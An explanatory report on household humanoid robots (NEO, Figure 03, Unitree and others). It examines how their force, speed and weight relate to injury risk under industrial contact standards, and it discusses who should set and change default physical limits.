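# Should a household robot's physical power be limited by default, and who should decide?

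## Home robots today and the terms of the question

A generalist home robot takes open-ended instructions, usually spoken, and handles whatever objects a home contains. Unlike a robot vacuum cleaner, which does one job with one tool, it has arms and hands, and its owner can ask it to fetch a glass of water, fold a shirt or make a bed. Since late 2025 several companies have taken orders from consumers for roughly human-shaped robots, and someone has to decide how hard these robots may push, how fast they may move and what they may pick up.

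An owner cooking pasta might ask a robot to carry a full pot of boiling water from the stove to the sink while a toddler is sitting on the floor along the way. One could argue that no robot should carry boiling water in a home with a small child, whatever the owner says. One could also argue that parents carry such pots every week, after moving the child or waiting a moment, and that a robot able to take the same care should do so too. Either view leaves open who should decide, since the owner gives the order, the maker built the arm and the toddler could be burned.

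### From a spoken request to a movement

To lift a pot when its owner asks, a robot has to perceive its surroundings, form a plan and send a stream of commands to its motors. In *Helix*, Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, describes control software that does this in two parts. The slower part, System 2, interprets the words and camera images and passes on a compact numerical summary of the goal. The faster part, System 1, converts that summary into motor commands 200 times a second, so it can correct a grip while the object is still moving. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version that controls the whole body. It uses cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips and the measured position of the robot's joints to direct the legs, torso, head, arms and individual fingers. It relies on a low-level controller that Figure's engineers trained entirely in simulation,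 in more than 200,000 virtual environments at once.

1X, a company with Norwegian roots and a factory in California, has tried a different planner for its robot NEO. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, the robot first generates a short video of how the task should look, then converts the video into movements. 1X says the robot can handle objects that nobody has demonstrated to it because the model learned from a very large amount of internet video. The robot still has trouble pouring, and it needs twelve seconds of computing for five seconds of movement. A toddler can cross a kitchen in twelve seconds, so any safeguard for the child has to react faster than this planner.

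Homes are hard for all such systems because no two are alike. Physical Intelligence, which writes control software for many kinds of robot, built its *π0.5* model (2025) to address what the company considers the biggest challenge in the field, doing even a simple task correctly in a new room or with new objects. The robot has to grip a handle of unfamiliar shape and treat a steaming pot differently from an empty one. Small error rates also add up. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and performs 99% of them as intended still makes 100 mistakes a day. Most mistakes in a living room would be as minor as dropping a sock, but a single slip with a steaming pot could burn someone.

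When the software cannot do a chore, a person can control the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation. 1X markets this feature of NEO as Expert Mode. The owner books a session and gives the operator access by voice or phone. The operator, a 1X employee in the United States, sees through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and steers the body with a virtual-reality headset. Light rings at the robot's ears change colour to show that a human is in control. Owners can also teleoperate the robot themselves from anywhere in the world. Teleoperation adds human judgement, but the operator's view is restricted. 1X promises to blur people in the operator's picture, or, according to The Robot Report, at least their faces, which could make it harder to see exactly what a child on the floor is doing while the robot carries hot water.

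### What is on sale or on trial at the end of 2026

NEO is the best-documented machine of this kind. Its launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), gives a price of $20,000 and a weight of 66 pounds (30 kg). The alternative to buying is $499 a month, which *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes as a rental with a six-month commitment. The robot is 168 cm tall and has a soft body in a knitted suit. Its maker, 1X, says that from the first day it will open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night, and that owners can book an expert for any chore it has not yet learned.

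How much of its work NEO does alone is uncertain. A product liability lawyer writing on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, puts the share at 60 to 70 per cent, with a teleoperator doing the rest. The launch statement gives no percentage and promises early owners "basic tasks". SMARTmania reports that a human steered the robot throughout one of the first press trials. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

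Reports also conflict on whether any paying customer has one. The lawyer on Mondaq writes that many of the new humanoids are consumer products already in use in homes, and the title of Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) translates roughly as "Humanoids have finally arrived in flats, with one awkward catch". 1X took bookings for 10,000 robots in five days in October 2025, with a refundable deposit of $200. But when production started in Hayward, California, in April 2026, 1X (2026) said the robots were going to its research laboratory and to internal home testing. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), published the same day in answer to customers asking where their robots were, gave the company's own team priority and promised the first customer deliveries before the end of the year.

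Nothing since then shows that those deliveries have happened. In the autumn, Market Business News found the order page still taking pre-orders. In November, Rachman and colleagues still described the humanoids that might one day tidy a home as prototypes. Late that month, *Robotmiljonären köper lyxstuga för 89 miljoner*, a Swedish report in Dagens PS on a seaside house bought by 1X's founder, noted that no one had confirmed that deliveries had begun. Most likely, NEO is working in the homes of 1X employees and paying customers are still waiting. The confusion probably arises because 1X itself describes its bookings as "sold".

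Cheaper robots are further along. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, has been shipping its R1 at $4,900, and the lawyer on Mondaq calls it an entry-level, home-capable machine. According to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, PrimeBOT, a newer Chinese entrant, began delivering its Q1 and T1 "personal robots" in seven cities on 1 October 2026, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), and announced its 10,000th unit in November. AiMOGA Robotics, a third Chinese company, opened worldwide pre-orders on 27 October for Mobo, a companion robot 0.9 metres tall. Its *Mobo Makes Global Debut and Opens Pre-Orders* (2026) lists mostly spoken uses: stories and English lessons for children, and conversation and reminders for older relatives.

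Shipment totals are a poor guide to what is in people's homes. Exame's *A China criou um robô de 4 metros que levanta meia tonelada* (2026) reports that the market research firm IDC counted almost 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, but that 69% of them went to research and education, shows and exhibitions, or government centres that collect training data. The founder of Unitree told Global Times that he expects commercial services to adopt robots before households do. Makers are therefore choosing the settings of robots that do chores before many families have lived with one.

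Figure 03 is not on sale. Figure placed it in homes in late 2025 for alpha testing, an early trial of an unfinished product. It has foam-padded limbs, and sensors in its hands detect forces as small as three grams. It has also produced the most informative public data on how household robots perform in unfamiliar homes.

For that test, published on 17 September 2026, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set the robot three chores: putting 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, folding towels and making a bed. The robot had already learned these chores elsewhere, and only the homes and objects were new to it, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Under the rules described in Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the robot had a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel, whose corners had to meet within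 an inch. Partial work earned no credit, and any human intervention for safety made the run a failure.

The robot completed 237 of 420 runs, or 56%, according to Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. A model with the same design and task data, but without prior training on Index, completed 9% (Леви gives 8.3%). Index is a dataset of human behaviour; Figure uses a phone app and wearable cameras to collect videos of people doing everyday things.

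These are the company's own figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that no independent reviewers have checked them. If they are right, the comparison isolates the effect of the dataset fairly well, because Figure kept everything else the same. The 56% is less useful as evidence about safety. It counts finished chores, so the other 44% would include both a run stopped because the robot was about to hurt someone and a run that left one toy under the sofa. None of the three chores involves heat, blades or a heavy load. A robot with this record might well be worth having to pick up toys, but it would be reckless to let it handle the pot on this evidence.

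### Capability, setting and control

The debate over limiting a household robot's power involves three questions that are easy to confuse but have separate answers. How much physical capability (force, speed, moving mass, reach) should the maker build into the robot? How much of that capability should be enabled when the robot leaves the factory? Who may change that setting afterwards?

NEO shows that a robot's strength, what it is allowed to do, and who decides are separate questions. 1X says that the body can lift more than twice its own weight. But the company blocks cooking at first, and it promises new abilities with every software update, which suggests that 1X will also decide when to lift the block. The owner can mark rooms that the robot must not enter. So a person who asks for "a weaker robot" might want smaller motors, a gentler factory setting, or a limit that the owner cannot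 remove. Smaller motors would limit the robot for its whole life, because no change in permissions could make them lift more. A gentler setting on strong motors can be changed, so it matters a great deal who is allowed to change it.

The limits also differ in kind. A cap is a limit on physical capability that someone fixes before the robot acts and that the robot's own reasoning cannot change. A hardware cap comes from the robot's body. The Swiss company that makes AIR, a factory robot on wheels, put the motors in the torso and moves the arms by tendons, so the arms have almost no mass and give way on contact. In a sales claim that captures the idea, Embodied AI (2026) says safety comes from "how it is built, not from software holding it back". A software cap is a limit in code on a body that could do more. For instance, a controller might limit an arm to half a metre a second when its motors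 could swing it at two. A task ban, such as NEO's block on cooking, forbids a kind of task or object regardless of the force involved.

Task bans, software caps and hardware caps each act at a different point between request and movement. A task ban applies to the request or the plan, so it works only if the software recognises the banned task, such as cooking. A software cap can act on the motor commands and needs only their numerical values. A hardware cap still works when all the software has failed.

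In the case of the pot, a ban on hot liquids would stop the errand, even on evenings when the child is asleep upstairs. A speed cap would let the robot carry the pot slowly. A hardware cap might leave the arm too weak to lift a full pot, but an arm that can lift a basket of wet laundry can probably lift the pot too, and making the arm soft on contact would not stop the water from scalding someone. The alternative to these limits is judgement in context, which means deciding what is safe based on the people and objects present and the purpose of the task. A robot with good judgement would leave the pot on the stove and ask the owner to pick up the toddler first.

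### The parties

Six parties have a stake in these choices. The maker builds the body and writes the software. It may be several firms, and the lawyer on Mondaq distinguishes the hardware manufacturer, the developer of the AI model and the integrator who combines them. The owner buys the robot, or rents it by subscription, and gives it orders. The household is everyone who lives with the robot, and its members may want different things from it.

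A bystander is anyone the robot could hurt who did not buy it or agree to it, such as a guest, a neighbour or a child. The toddler on the kitchen floor is a bystander despite belonging to the household. The case is hard largely because the person who would normally consent for the child is the one who wants the pot moved.

The remote operator may be a company employee or the owner on a business trip. During a session, the operator chooses the robot's actions in place of the software. Hardware caps apply to everyone, but the maker has to decide whether software caps and task bans also apply to the operator. The regulator is the public authority that can set rules for all the others, before a sale or after an accident. The same lawyer argues that the United States has no coherent framework for home humanoids yet.

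## How a home robot can injure someone, and what strength has to do with it

A robot that carries a pot of boiling water past a toddler could hurt the child in several ways. Its arm could hit the child or press the child against a cupboard. The robot could fall over. It could drop the pot, or spill some of the water while gripping it firmly. Making the robot weaker, slower or lighter helps with some of these far more than with others.

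| Route to injury | Less force | Less speed | Less weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: a moving part hits someone | Hardly helps | Helps most | Helps |
| Clamping: a part presses someone against something | Helps most | Helps | Helps a little |
| The robot falls on someone | May cause more falls | Helps a little | Helps most |
| The robot drops a load | Mixed: it lifts less but grips worse | Hardly helps | Helps if the load is lighter |
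| Harm through an object or substance (scald, cut, fumes) | Hardly helps | Helps against spills | Does not help |

The entry on force and impact follows from how collisions work, though it may look wrong because most people would expect a strong robot to hit harder than a weak one.

### Impact

Engineers have worked out contact limits mainly for factories. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct the reasoning behind the specification step by step and note that the 2025 edition of the industrial standard ISO 10218-2 adopted the specification's contact limits unchanged.

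The specification treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the robot, the other is the body part, and the spring stands for the flesh. As the robot hits, the spring shortens and the person starts to move, until both masses travel at the same speed. At that instant the spring is at its shortest and the force on the flesh is at its peak. Because total momentum stays constant, the energy in the spring at that instant has to be ½μv², where v is the speed of approach and μ is the reduced mass, which combines the two masses:

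1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F²/2k. If F is the largest force that the body part should have to bear, setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the robot may make contact:

v = F/√(μk)

For m_robot, the specification uses a rule of thumb: half of the arm's moving mass plus the whole load.

*Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a leaflet for companies from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), lists the limits. For the chest, it gives a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a force limit of 140 newtons, which doubles to 280 if the person is free to move back. The specification treats the mass behind the chest as 40 kg. An arm with 4 kg of moving mass, holding a 2 kg saucepan, has an m_robot of 4 kg, so μ is about 3.6 kg and the permitted speed is 0.93 metres per second. With a 20 kg load,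 m_robot rises to 22 kg and the permitted speed drops to 0.47 metres per second. In both cases the chest absorbs about 1.6 joules, roughly the energy of a 200-gram apple after falling 80 centimetres.

The formula contains no term for the strength of the motors. The force peaks about 19 milliseconds after the saucepan arm first touches the chest, and a motor can add little in that time. A weak arm and a strong arm with the same weight, speed and gearing therefore do about the same damage in a bump. The robot also has little time to pull back, since the fast half of Figure's Helix software sends only about four commands in 19 milliseconds.

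A household robot also moves its whole body, unlike a factory arm on a fixed base. For a 30 kg robot walking with empty hands, the same rule of thumb gives an m_robot of 15 kg and a permitted speed of about 0.54 metres per second. NEO walks at 1.4 metres per second, according to iFixit, a repair website. An adult who walked into another adult at that speed would exceed the limit too, so this hardly proves that NEO is dangerous. Its soft body also helps. A cover with the same stiffness as the chest would halve the combined stiffness and raise the permitted speed by about 40%, as long as the cover does not compress all the way.

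The speed of the hands is more worrying. iFixit lists a maximum of 8 metres per second, and at that speed the hand and whatever moves with it would need an effective mass of less than 50 grams to stay within the chest limit. 1X presumably keeps the hands much slower near people, but then safety depends on a software cap.

The best-documented injury of this kind happened in June 2026, when a Unitree G1 humanoid kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial arts show in Xinjiang, China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) cites Shanghai Daily's report that he was not seriously hurt and that his mother complained about the staff's slow reaction. East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026) describes a video in which the robot turns in a circle to raise its leg and its foot hits a child standing close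 by. Chinese state media said the park then paused the show. The robot seems to have been following a fixed routine without reacting to the crowd. A lower speed would have softened the kick, but a rule that the robot stops when anyone comes within reach of its legs would have prevented it without making the robot weaker.

### Clamping

ISO distinguishes a bump, in which the person can recoil, from contact that can trap a body part between the robot and something else. In a kitchen, the robot might trap someone's forearm against the worktop, or a child's fingers in a cupboard door it is closing.

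The permitted force no longer doubles in this case, so the chest limit stays at 140 newtons. The person also cannot move away, which is equivalent to making m_person infinite in the formula. The permitted speed for the arm with the saucepan drops from 0.93 to 0.44 metres per second, and with the 20 kg load it is 0.19. Zanella and colleagues argue that the specification is too lenient here, because it lowers the force but still uses the person's ordinary mass. The error is largest for the neck, hands and arms, which have little mass.

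Motor strength matters much more in clamping than in a bump, because the motors can keep pushing after first contact. iFixit says NEO can hold 8 kg in one outstretched hand, which means it can push with at least 80 newtons, still under the chest limit. But iFixit also says NEO can lift 70 kg, which means its body can exert nearly 700 newtons. Weaker motors would make such a squeeze impossible, while a strong robot's safety depends on its software detecting the contact and making the robot back off.

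People trapped by a robot also need a way to get free. DGUV requires one in factories, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes. According to its specifications, NEO has joints without pinch points, which should protect fingers from its elbows and knees, but fingers could still get caught between its forearm and a fridge.

A robot's speed limit therefore depends on what it can detect about the person in front of it. Zanella and colleagues calculated the limits for the Franka Panda, a common research arm, with nothing in its hand. If the person can recoil, the arm may touch the chest at about 1.5 metres per second on average, but the face at only 0.22. If the controller cannot detect which body part the arm might hit, or whether the person has room to recoil, it has to use the limit for a face against a wall. That limit is 0.10 metres per second under the rule of thumb for the robot's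 mass, so the hand would take ten seconds to travel one metre. If the robot could reliably recognise people and walls, the arm could move more than ten times as fast in many situations.

### Whose pain the limits describe

The limits are based on data from adults. A team at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which pain began. DGUV's leaflet says the pressure limits correspond to the third quartile of the results. If "third quartile" has its usual meaning, three quarters of the participants had begun to feel pain by the time the pressure reached the limit. The limits on total force are based on a review of 180 publications and mark the onset of slight injury. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* gives swelling and a minor bruise as examples.

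These thresholds are sensible for a factory worker, who may get a bruise and will recover. ISO says its specification does not apply to non-industrial robots, though its principles can be useful elsewhere, and DGUV's leaflet explicitly excludes household robots. But we have no better numbers, so the question is how these thresholds would have to change for a toddler.

Changing only the body mass in the formula makes the speed limit less safe for a child. If the mass behind the chest is 10 kg instead of 40, the permitted speed for the arm with the saucepan rises from 0.93 to 1.05 metres per second, because a lighter body gives way sooner. The formula must also use a lower value for F, the force that a child's chest can bear, and the permitted speed falls in proportion to F. The Mainz study doesn't provide that value because it tested adults.

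Children's height creates another problem. DGUV wants workplaces laid out so that robots cannot touch anyone's head, which a factory can arrange because workers stand in known places. In a home, a toddler sitting on the kitchen floor has their face at the height of an adult's shin. The specification allows 260 newtons on the shin in a free bump but only 65 on the face, where it does not permit the usual doubling. A robot that applies the shin limit to everything near the floor could hit the child's face with four times the permitted force.

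Frail adults raise the same difficulty, because a push that would at most bruise a healthy adult can fracture brittle bones. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, conclude that acceptable limits depend on the person and the situation, and that contact near a premature baby's head would need separate evidence. A maker that set a single cap for all households would have to make it low enough for the frailest person in any of them, or accept that it was too high for some people.

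### Gears, tendons and blows to the head

Two robot arms of equal weight can hit with very different energy at the same speed because of their motors and gearing. Most small electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, so designers put gears between the motor and the joint. At a ratio of 100:1, the motor turns a hundred times for each turn of the joint. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the rotor's effective inertia at the joint is 10,000 times its actual inertia. Engineers call this reflected inertia, and it grows with the square of the gear ratio.

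*Motor Physics*, a tutorial by a 1X employee, illustrates this with a 3 kg wheel that turns a lever. Stopping the wheel takes 3 joules. If two wheels, each with half the mass, replace it, and one turns the lever at the old speed while the other spins ten times faster behind a gear, stopping both takes about 150 joules, although the lever looks the same from outside. With a gear ratio of 100:1, it takes 15,000 joules.

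The wheels in that example are much larger than any rotor in a robot's arm, so the example overstates the energy of a real collision. A more realistic rotor might weigh 100 grams and have a radius of 3 centimetres. Behind a stiff 100:1 gear, it adds as much inertia as a 1.8 kg weight held half a metre from the joint. With a 10:1 gear, it adds only as much as an 18-gram weight. The rule of thumb in ISO/TS 15066 includes the arm's mass and load but not its gear ratio, so it can understate the danger of a heavily geared arm.

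1X has built its robot around this effect. Its *NEO's Hands* (2026) describes motors in the forearm that pull the fingers by tendons at ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1. The company says 100:1 and 200:1 are common in the field. When something hits the fingers, they give way and turn the motors backwards. 1X says its footage shows this when someone slaps the hand, strikes it with a hammer or catches it in a closing drawer. Because little force is lost in the transmission, 1X can also calculate a joint's torque from its motor's torque, which should help the robot detect that it has touched someone.

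The real gain is probably smaller than the square of the ratio, because a motor that needs less gearing has to produce more torque itself and usually has a bigger rotor. The tendon drive still reduces the harm from a bump, but it leaves most of the hand's strength in place, and with it the danger of a squeeze. A finger of this hand can press with up to 45 newtons.

For blows to the head, robot engineers often borrow a measure from car crash tests, the head injury criterion (HIC). It takes the average acceleration of the head over a short interval, raises it to the power of 2.5 and multiplies the result by the length of the interval. The worst interval counts:

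HIC = maximum of (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

Time is measured in seconds and acceleration in multiples of g, the acceleration of gravity. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger note in *Requirements for Safe Robots* that some early robotics papers used metres per second squared instead. Because of the exponent, this mistake makes a blow look about 300 times worse than it is.

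NEO's specifications give a head injury criterion (HIC) below 250. American crash rules allow 700 for a dummy of an average man and 390 for one of a one-year-old, but 250 can still mean a hard blow. A head that accelerates at 49 g for 15 milliseconds scores about 250 and ends up moving at 7 metres per second. The figure also means little without a description of the test, and iFixit lists it without specifying whether it refers to a slow arm, a hand at full speed or a falling robot. HIC is calculated from head acceleration, so it doesn't measure the risk of a cut or a finger in the eye. It is relevant to severe head injuries, such as the skull fractures that a former employee's lawsuit alleges Figure's robots are strong enough to cause.

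### Falling robots and dropped loads

A fall releases far more energy than any contact the industrial limits allow. If the centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, a 30 kg robot releases about 235 joules and a 70 kg robot about 550, roughly 150 and 350 times the 1.6 joules allowed when a robot arm hits the chest. Much of the energy would go into the floor or the robot's own frame, and a robot that folds at the knees comes down more gently. But a child on the floor has no room to recoil. After the fall, a 30 kg robot resting on a child's chest presses with nearly 300 newtons, twice what the limits allow for a trapped adult. Capping the motors' force would not reduce this, because the robot's weight presses down even with the motors off.

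Weaker legs could make falls more frequent, since a two-legged robot needs quick, strong steps to catch itself when it stumbles. Cutting the power is also risky because a standing humanoid, unlike a factory arm that stays where it stops, collapses unless it has brakes or time to kneel. Low weight is the most dependable protection, which gives the 30 kg NEO an advantage over a 70 kg robot.

In August 2026 a humanoid robot at the World Robot Conference in Beijing reportedly lost its remote-control connection, fell onto its back and began to thrash. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) reports that several engineers tried to hold it down and seemed unable to switch it off immediately. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) attributes the episode to a technical malfunction, and nothing suggests that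 the robot was acting on its own. NDTV also reports that in May a robot at a school sports day in Xinjiang tripped, fell and kept throwing kung fu kicks while the performers around it backed away.

Other falls damaged only the machines. Landymore (2026) reports in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* that a Chinese robot training for a competition ran into a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks. In October, Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Unitree intends that model for security and rescue work.

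None of this happened in a home. Robots that do flips and kung fu probably fall more often than robots that fold towels, and people film the spectacular failures, so these cases are poor evidence of how often a household robot will fall. The Beijing case is more useful as evidence of what can happen after a fall, because the robot kept moving its limbs violently and trained staff standing beside it struggled to stop it. A parent alone in a kitchen would have had a harder time. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found growing interest in controllers that cope with hardware faults and falls, but safety standards that lag behind the technology.

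The energy of a dropped load, like that of a falling robot, depends on its weight and the height of the fall. A half-kilogram jar that falls one metre lands with 5 joules, three times the limit for a robot arm hitting the chest, and it may well land on a head. NEO can carry 25 kg according to its specifications, and a box of that weight falling one metre would release slightly more energy than the robot itself toppling over. A cap on payload therefore clearly reduces the danger from dropped loads. A cap on grip force can increase it, because a weaker grip lets more things slip. 1X has given NEO's fingertips sensors that detect an object starting to slide, so that the hand can tighten in time. A power failure is harder to guard against, because fingers that give way easily when pushed also tend to open under a heavy load once the motors stop, unless something locks them.

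### Hot, sharp and poisonous things

The contact formula assumes that something blunt touches the skin. For edges and points, the specification has separate limits on pressure, which permit much less force because the contact area is so small. DGUV's limit for the breastbone is 120 newtons per square centimetre if the person cannot move back. For a knife tip of one square millimetre, that allows 1.2 newtons, less than the weight of a typical chef's knife. Any useful arm could exceed this. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea, who was responsible for technical compliance at the robot maker Universal Robots, asked an industry audience whether work with a "wimpy" robot was still acceptable if the robot was handling a knife.

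The model does not cover heat or chemicals. Pagliarani and colleagues list thermal, electrical and chemical hazards among those that need criteria of their own. Water just off the boil scalds a small child almost at once, however gently it lands. A robot cleaning a bathroom could pour bleach onto an acidic descaler and release chlorine gas, which takes only enough strength to unscrew two caps. Moving slowly would reduce spills but would not prevent the gas. Banning certain tasks could prevent both accidents, and so could a robot that recognised the danger, which is the aim of research on semantic safety.

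Caps on force and speed can limit how hard a robot's arm hits or squeezes someone, but caps that leave the robot useful will not prevent burns from hot drinks. A full cup of tea weighs about as much as a glass of water, so any cap that lets the robot bring its owner a drink also lets it carry something that can scald a child. 1X blocks its NEO robot from cooking at first, but lists pouring tea from a kettle among the things NEO's hands can do.

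## What chores need strength, and what a weak robot cannot do

A cap on force doesn't limit a robot in chores that need less force than the cap allows. Most objects in a home are light, so a fairly weak robot could do a lot of housework if it had the skill. It could not lift heavy loads or people, or open tight lids, and these tasks matter most to owners who are old or disabled.

*The Design of Stretch* (Kemp, Edsinger and colleagues, 2021) cites the measured figures below for several household tasks. Stretch is a light wheeled robot with a single telescoping arm, and all four authors either work for its maker, Hello Robot, or earn royalties from the company. The other figures are rough estimates from ordinary weights. For instance, a 5-litre pot holds 5 kg of water and weighs a kilogram or two itself.

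| Chore | Demand | Basis | Strength | Heat or blades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | Under 1 kg | Estimate | Little | No |
| Fetching an everyday object | Under 1.2 kg | Measured | Little | Depends on the object |
| Opening a drawer or cabinet | Often under 20 N | Measured | Little | No |
| Wiping or shaving a face | Under 10 N | Measured | Little | Blade for shaving |
| Washing dishes | Under 2 kg per item | Estimate | Little | Hot water, knives |
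| Ironing a shirt | 1–2 kg | Estimate | Little | Heat |
| Opening a tight jar | 4 N·m of twist, 230 N of squeeze | Estimate | Strong grip | No |
| Lifting a full 5-litre pot | 6–7 kg | Estimate | Moderate | Heat |
| Carrying a bag of shopping | 5–10 kg | Estimate | Moderate | No |
| Pushing a 50 kg sofa | About 200 N | Estimate | High | No |
| Helping a fallen adult up | Up to 70 kg, or 690 N | Estimate | Very high | No |

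The pot is the only chore in the table that combines heat with a fair amount of weight, so force caps and bans on hot or sharp things rule out different chores. A robot with a strict force cap can iron but can't move the sofa or lift a fallen adult, while a robot banned from using heat and blades can do both of those but can't iron.

Opening a jar is harder than it looks because the hand has to grip the lid as well as turn it. The largest torque that fingers can apply is the friction coefficient times their total squeeze times the radius of the lid. For a lid 7 cm across and a friction coefficient of 0.5, a torque of 4 newton-metres takes about 230 newtons of squeeze. 1X rates the wrist torque of NEO's latest hands at 17.75 newton-metres, which is more than enough. But five fingertips at their maximum of 45 newtons each supply only 225 newtons, so a lid that tight would be about at NEO's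 limit, and a rubber jar opener would help the robot as much as it helps people.

### What NEO can lift

1X's order page, *NEO*, rates the NEO robot at 8 kg for one arm, 25 kg for carrying and 70 kg for lifting. According to eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*, the 70 kg applies to brief tasks and the 25 kg to normal operation. If the ratings are right, NEO can carry two heavy bags of shopping and lift a full pot, although the pot is close to the one-arm limit.

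Balance probably limits the robot more than its motors do. A robot standing still stays upright only while the combined centre of mass of robot and load is above its feet. For every 10 cm that the centre of a 70 kg load lies in front of the toes, a 30 kg robot has to hold its own centre of mass 23 cm behind the toes. NEO might manage this with a compact weight held against its body, but a person who has just fallen is neither compact nor still.

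Even light pushing and pulling can unbalance a light robot. If NEO stands upright with its centre of mass 10 cm from the edge of its feet, pulling on a handle one metre up with about 30 newtons of force will start to tip it, unless it leans or takes a step. An early NEO nearly fell at the dishwasher in a 2025 press trial run by Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal, according to Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025). Notebookcheck's *Humanoid home robot tested* adds that the fridge door was the main obstacle when the robot fetched a bottle of water. Clumsy remote control may have contributed to these problems as much as low weight did.

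NEO also failed to crack a walnut in its hand during that test. Notebookcheck calls this "apparently intentional", because the design favours finesse over force. The Uncanny Squad's newsletter *5 surprising truths about neo the 20 000 robot butler*, a weaker source, attributes the failure to 1X designing the fingers to be about as strong as a person's. Most people can't crack a walnut with their fingers either. A shell usually takes a few hundred newtons, and four fingers on NEO's newer hands, pressing with 45 newtons each, would supply 180, so they might fail too. The failure is decent evidence that the tested robot did not have a superhuman grip, but it gives little reason to think the robot was too weak for housework.

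### A principle or a stage

It is unclear whether 1X means to keep NEO's strength limited. In Moonshots Podcast's *moonshots ep188 humanoid robots home transcript* (2025), 1X's founder, Bernt Børnich, recalls setting out to build a robot that could not harm people and was as strong as a human. Taken literally, these aims conflict, since anyone of ordinary strength can injure someone. They conflict less when the robot bumps into someone, because low weight and light gearing protect people even if the motors are strong.

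When one of the podcast's hosts asked a NEO to carry his bag, he was told that this "might hit some safety limits". The robot then took a few steps with the bag. If a bag came close to the limit, 1X had probably set a software cap far below the 70 kg in the specifications.

1X intends its ban on cooking to be temporary. In *Cooking With NEO Beta and Nick DiGiovanni*, Sleeper (2024) describes how 1X filmed a prototype preparing a steak dinner. A human operator steered it through everything from seasoning the meat to taking it out of the pan, someone else had to turn on the burner, and a bottle of olive oil got knocked over. Sleeper explains that NEO will not cook for its first owners straight away because 1X wants it to gain experience with safer tasks before it handles sharp or hot objects.

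This is a reasonable order for introducing chores, but a robot learns only part of what it needs to know about pans by handling towels. Its work with towels can show how often its hands drop things, but not whether it notices that a handle is hot or that a child has come into the kitchen. Sleeper also gives no error rate at which 1X would lift the ban, so owners can't tell how close NEO is to meeting the company's standard.

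In 2025 Børnich told the Wall Street Journal that NEO could not pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things, as Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports. But SMARTmania describes demonstrations from 2026 in which NEO steams and irons a shirt, and a hot iron can burn a child as badly as a hot pan can. The demonstrations suggest that 1X does not object to hot tools in principle, though a company may reasonably show in its own laboratory what it does not yet permit in homes.

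1X also doesn't treat the robot's strength as fixed. According to IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robot Designed to Automate Home Chores*, the company first said that NEO could carry 44 pounds (20 kg). The rating has since risen by a quarter, while the robot's weight has stayed the same. In July 2026, 1X announced the new hands as a way to "remove the hardware ceiling" on what humanoid robots can do. 1X claims "near human-level" strength in one part of the announcement and hands that "match or surpass" human ones in another. The Next Web (2026) was impressed by the hands but wanted to see NEO do an ordinary chore from start to finish.

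The robot's light body seems to be a lasting design choice, while its hands keep getting stronger and the cooking ban is temporary. As the hands get stronger, protecting a child's fingers depends more on software and less on a hardware limit.

### The price of a light body

Kemp and colleagues accepted trade-offs to keep their robot Stretch light, partly because greater mass makes collisions and falls worse. They gave it wheels so that it would not have to balance on legs. Stretch weighs 23 kg and sold for about $20,000, while they list the PR2, an older two-armed research robot, at 220 kg and $400,000.

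Their basic formula for its payload works like a seesaw. The wheel nearest the load is the pivot, with the robot's weight on one side and the load on the other:

m_load = m_robot × d_robot / d_load

Here d_robot is the horizontal distance from the pivot to the robot's centre of mass, and d_load is the distance from the pivot to the load. A robot can hold twice as much if it is twice as heavy or if its centre of mass is twice as far from the pivot. It can hold half as much if its arm reaches twice as far. After adjusting the formula for the robot's three wheels, Kemp and colleagues predicted that Stretch would tip with 3.47 kg at full reach, and they measured 3.46 kg.

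Tipping also limits Stretch's pull to about 24 newtons at a height of one metre, slightly more than many drawers need. Its motors can produce much more force. When Kemp and colleagues fixed a force gauge to the ground and switched off the software limits, the robot pulled with more than 70 newtons. Stretch's low weight therefore acts as a hardware limit that stronger motors would not raise.

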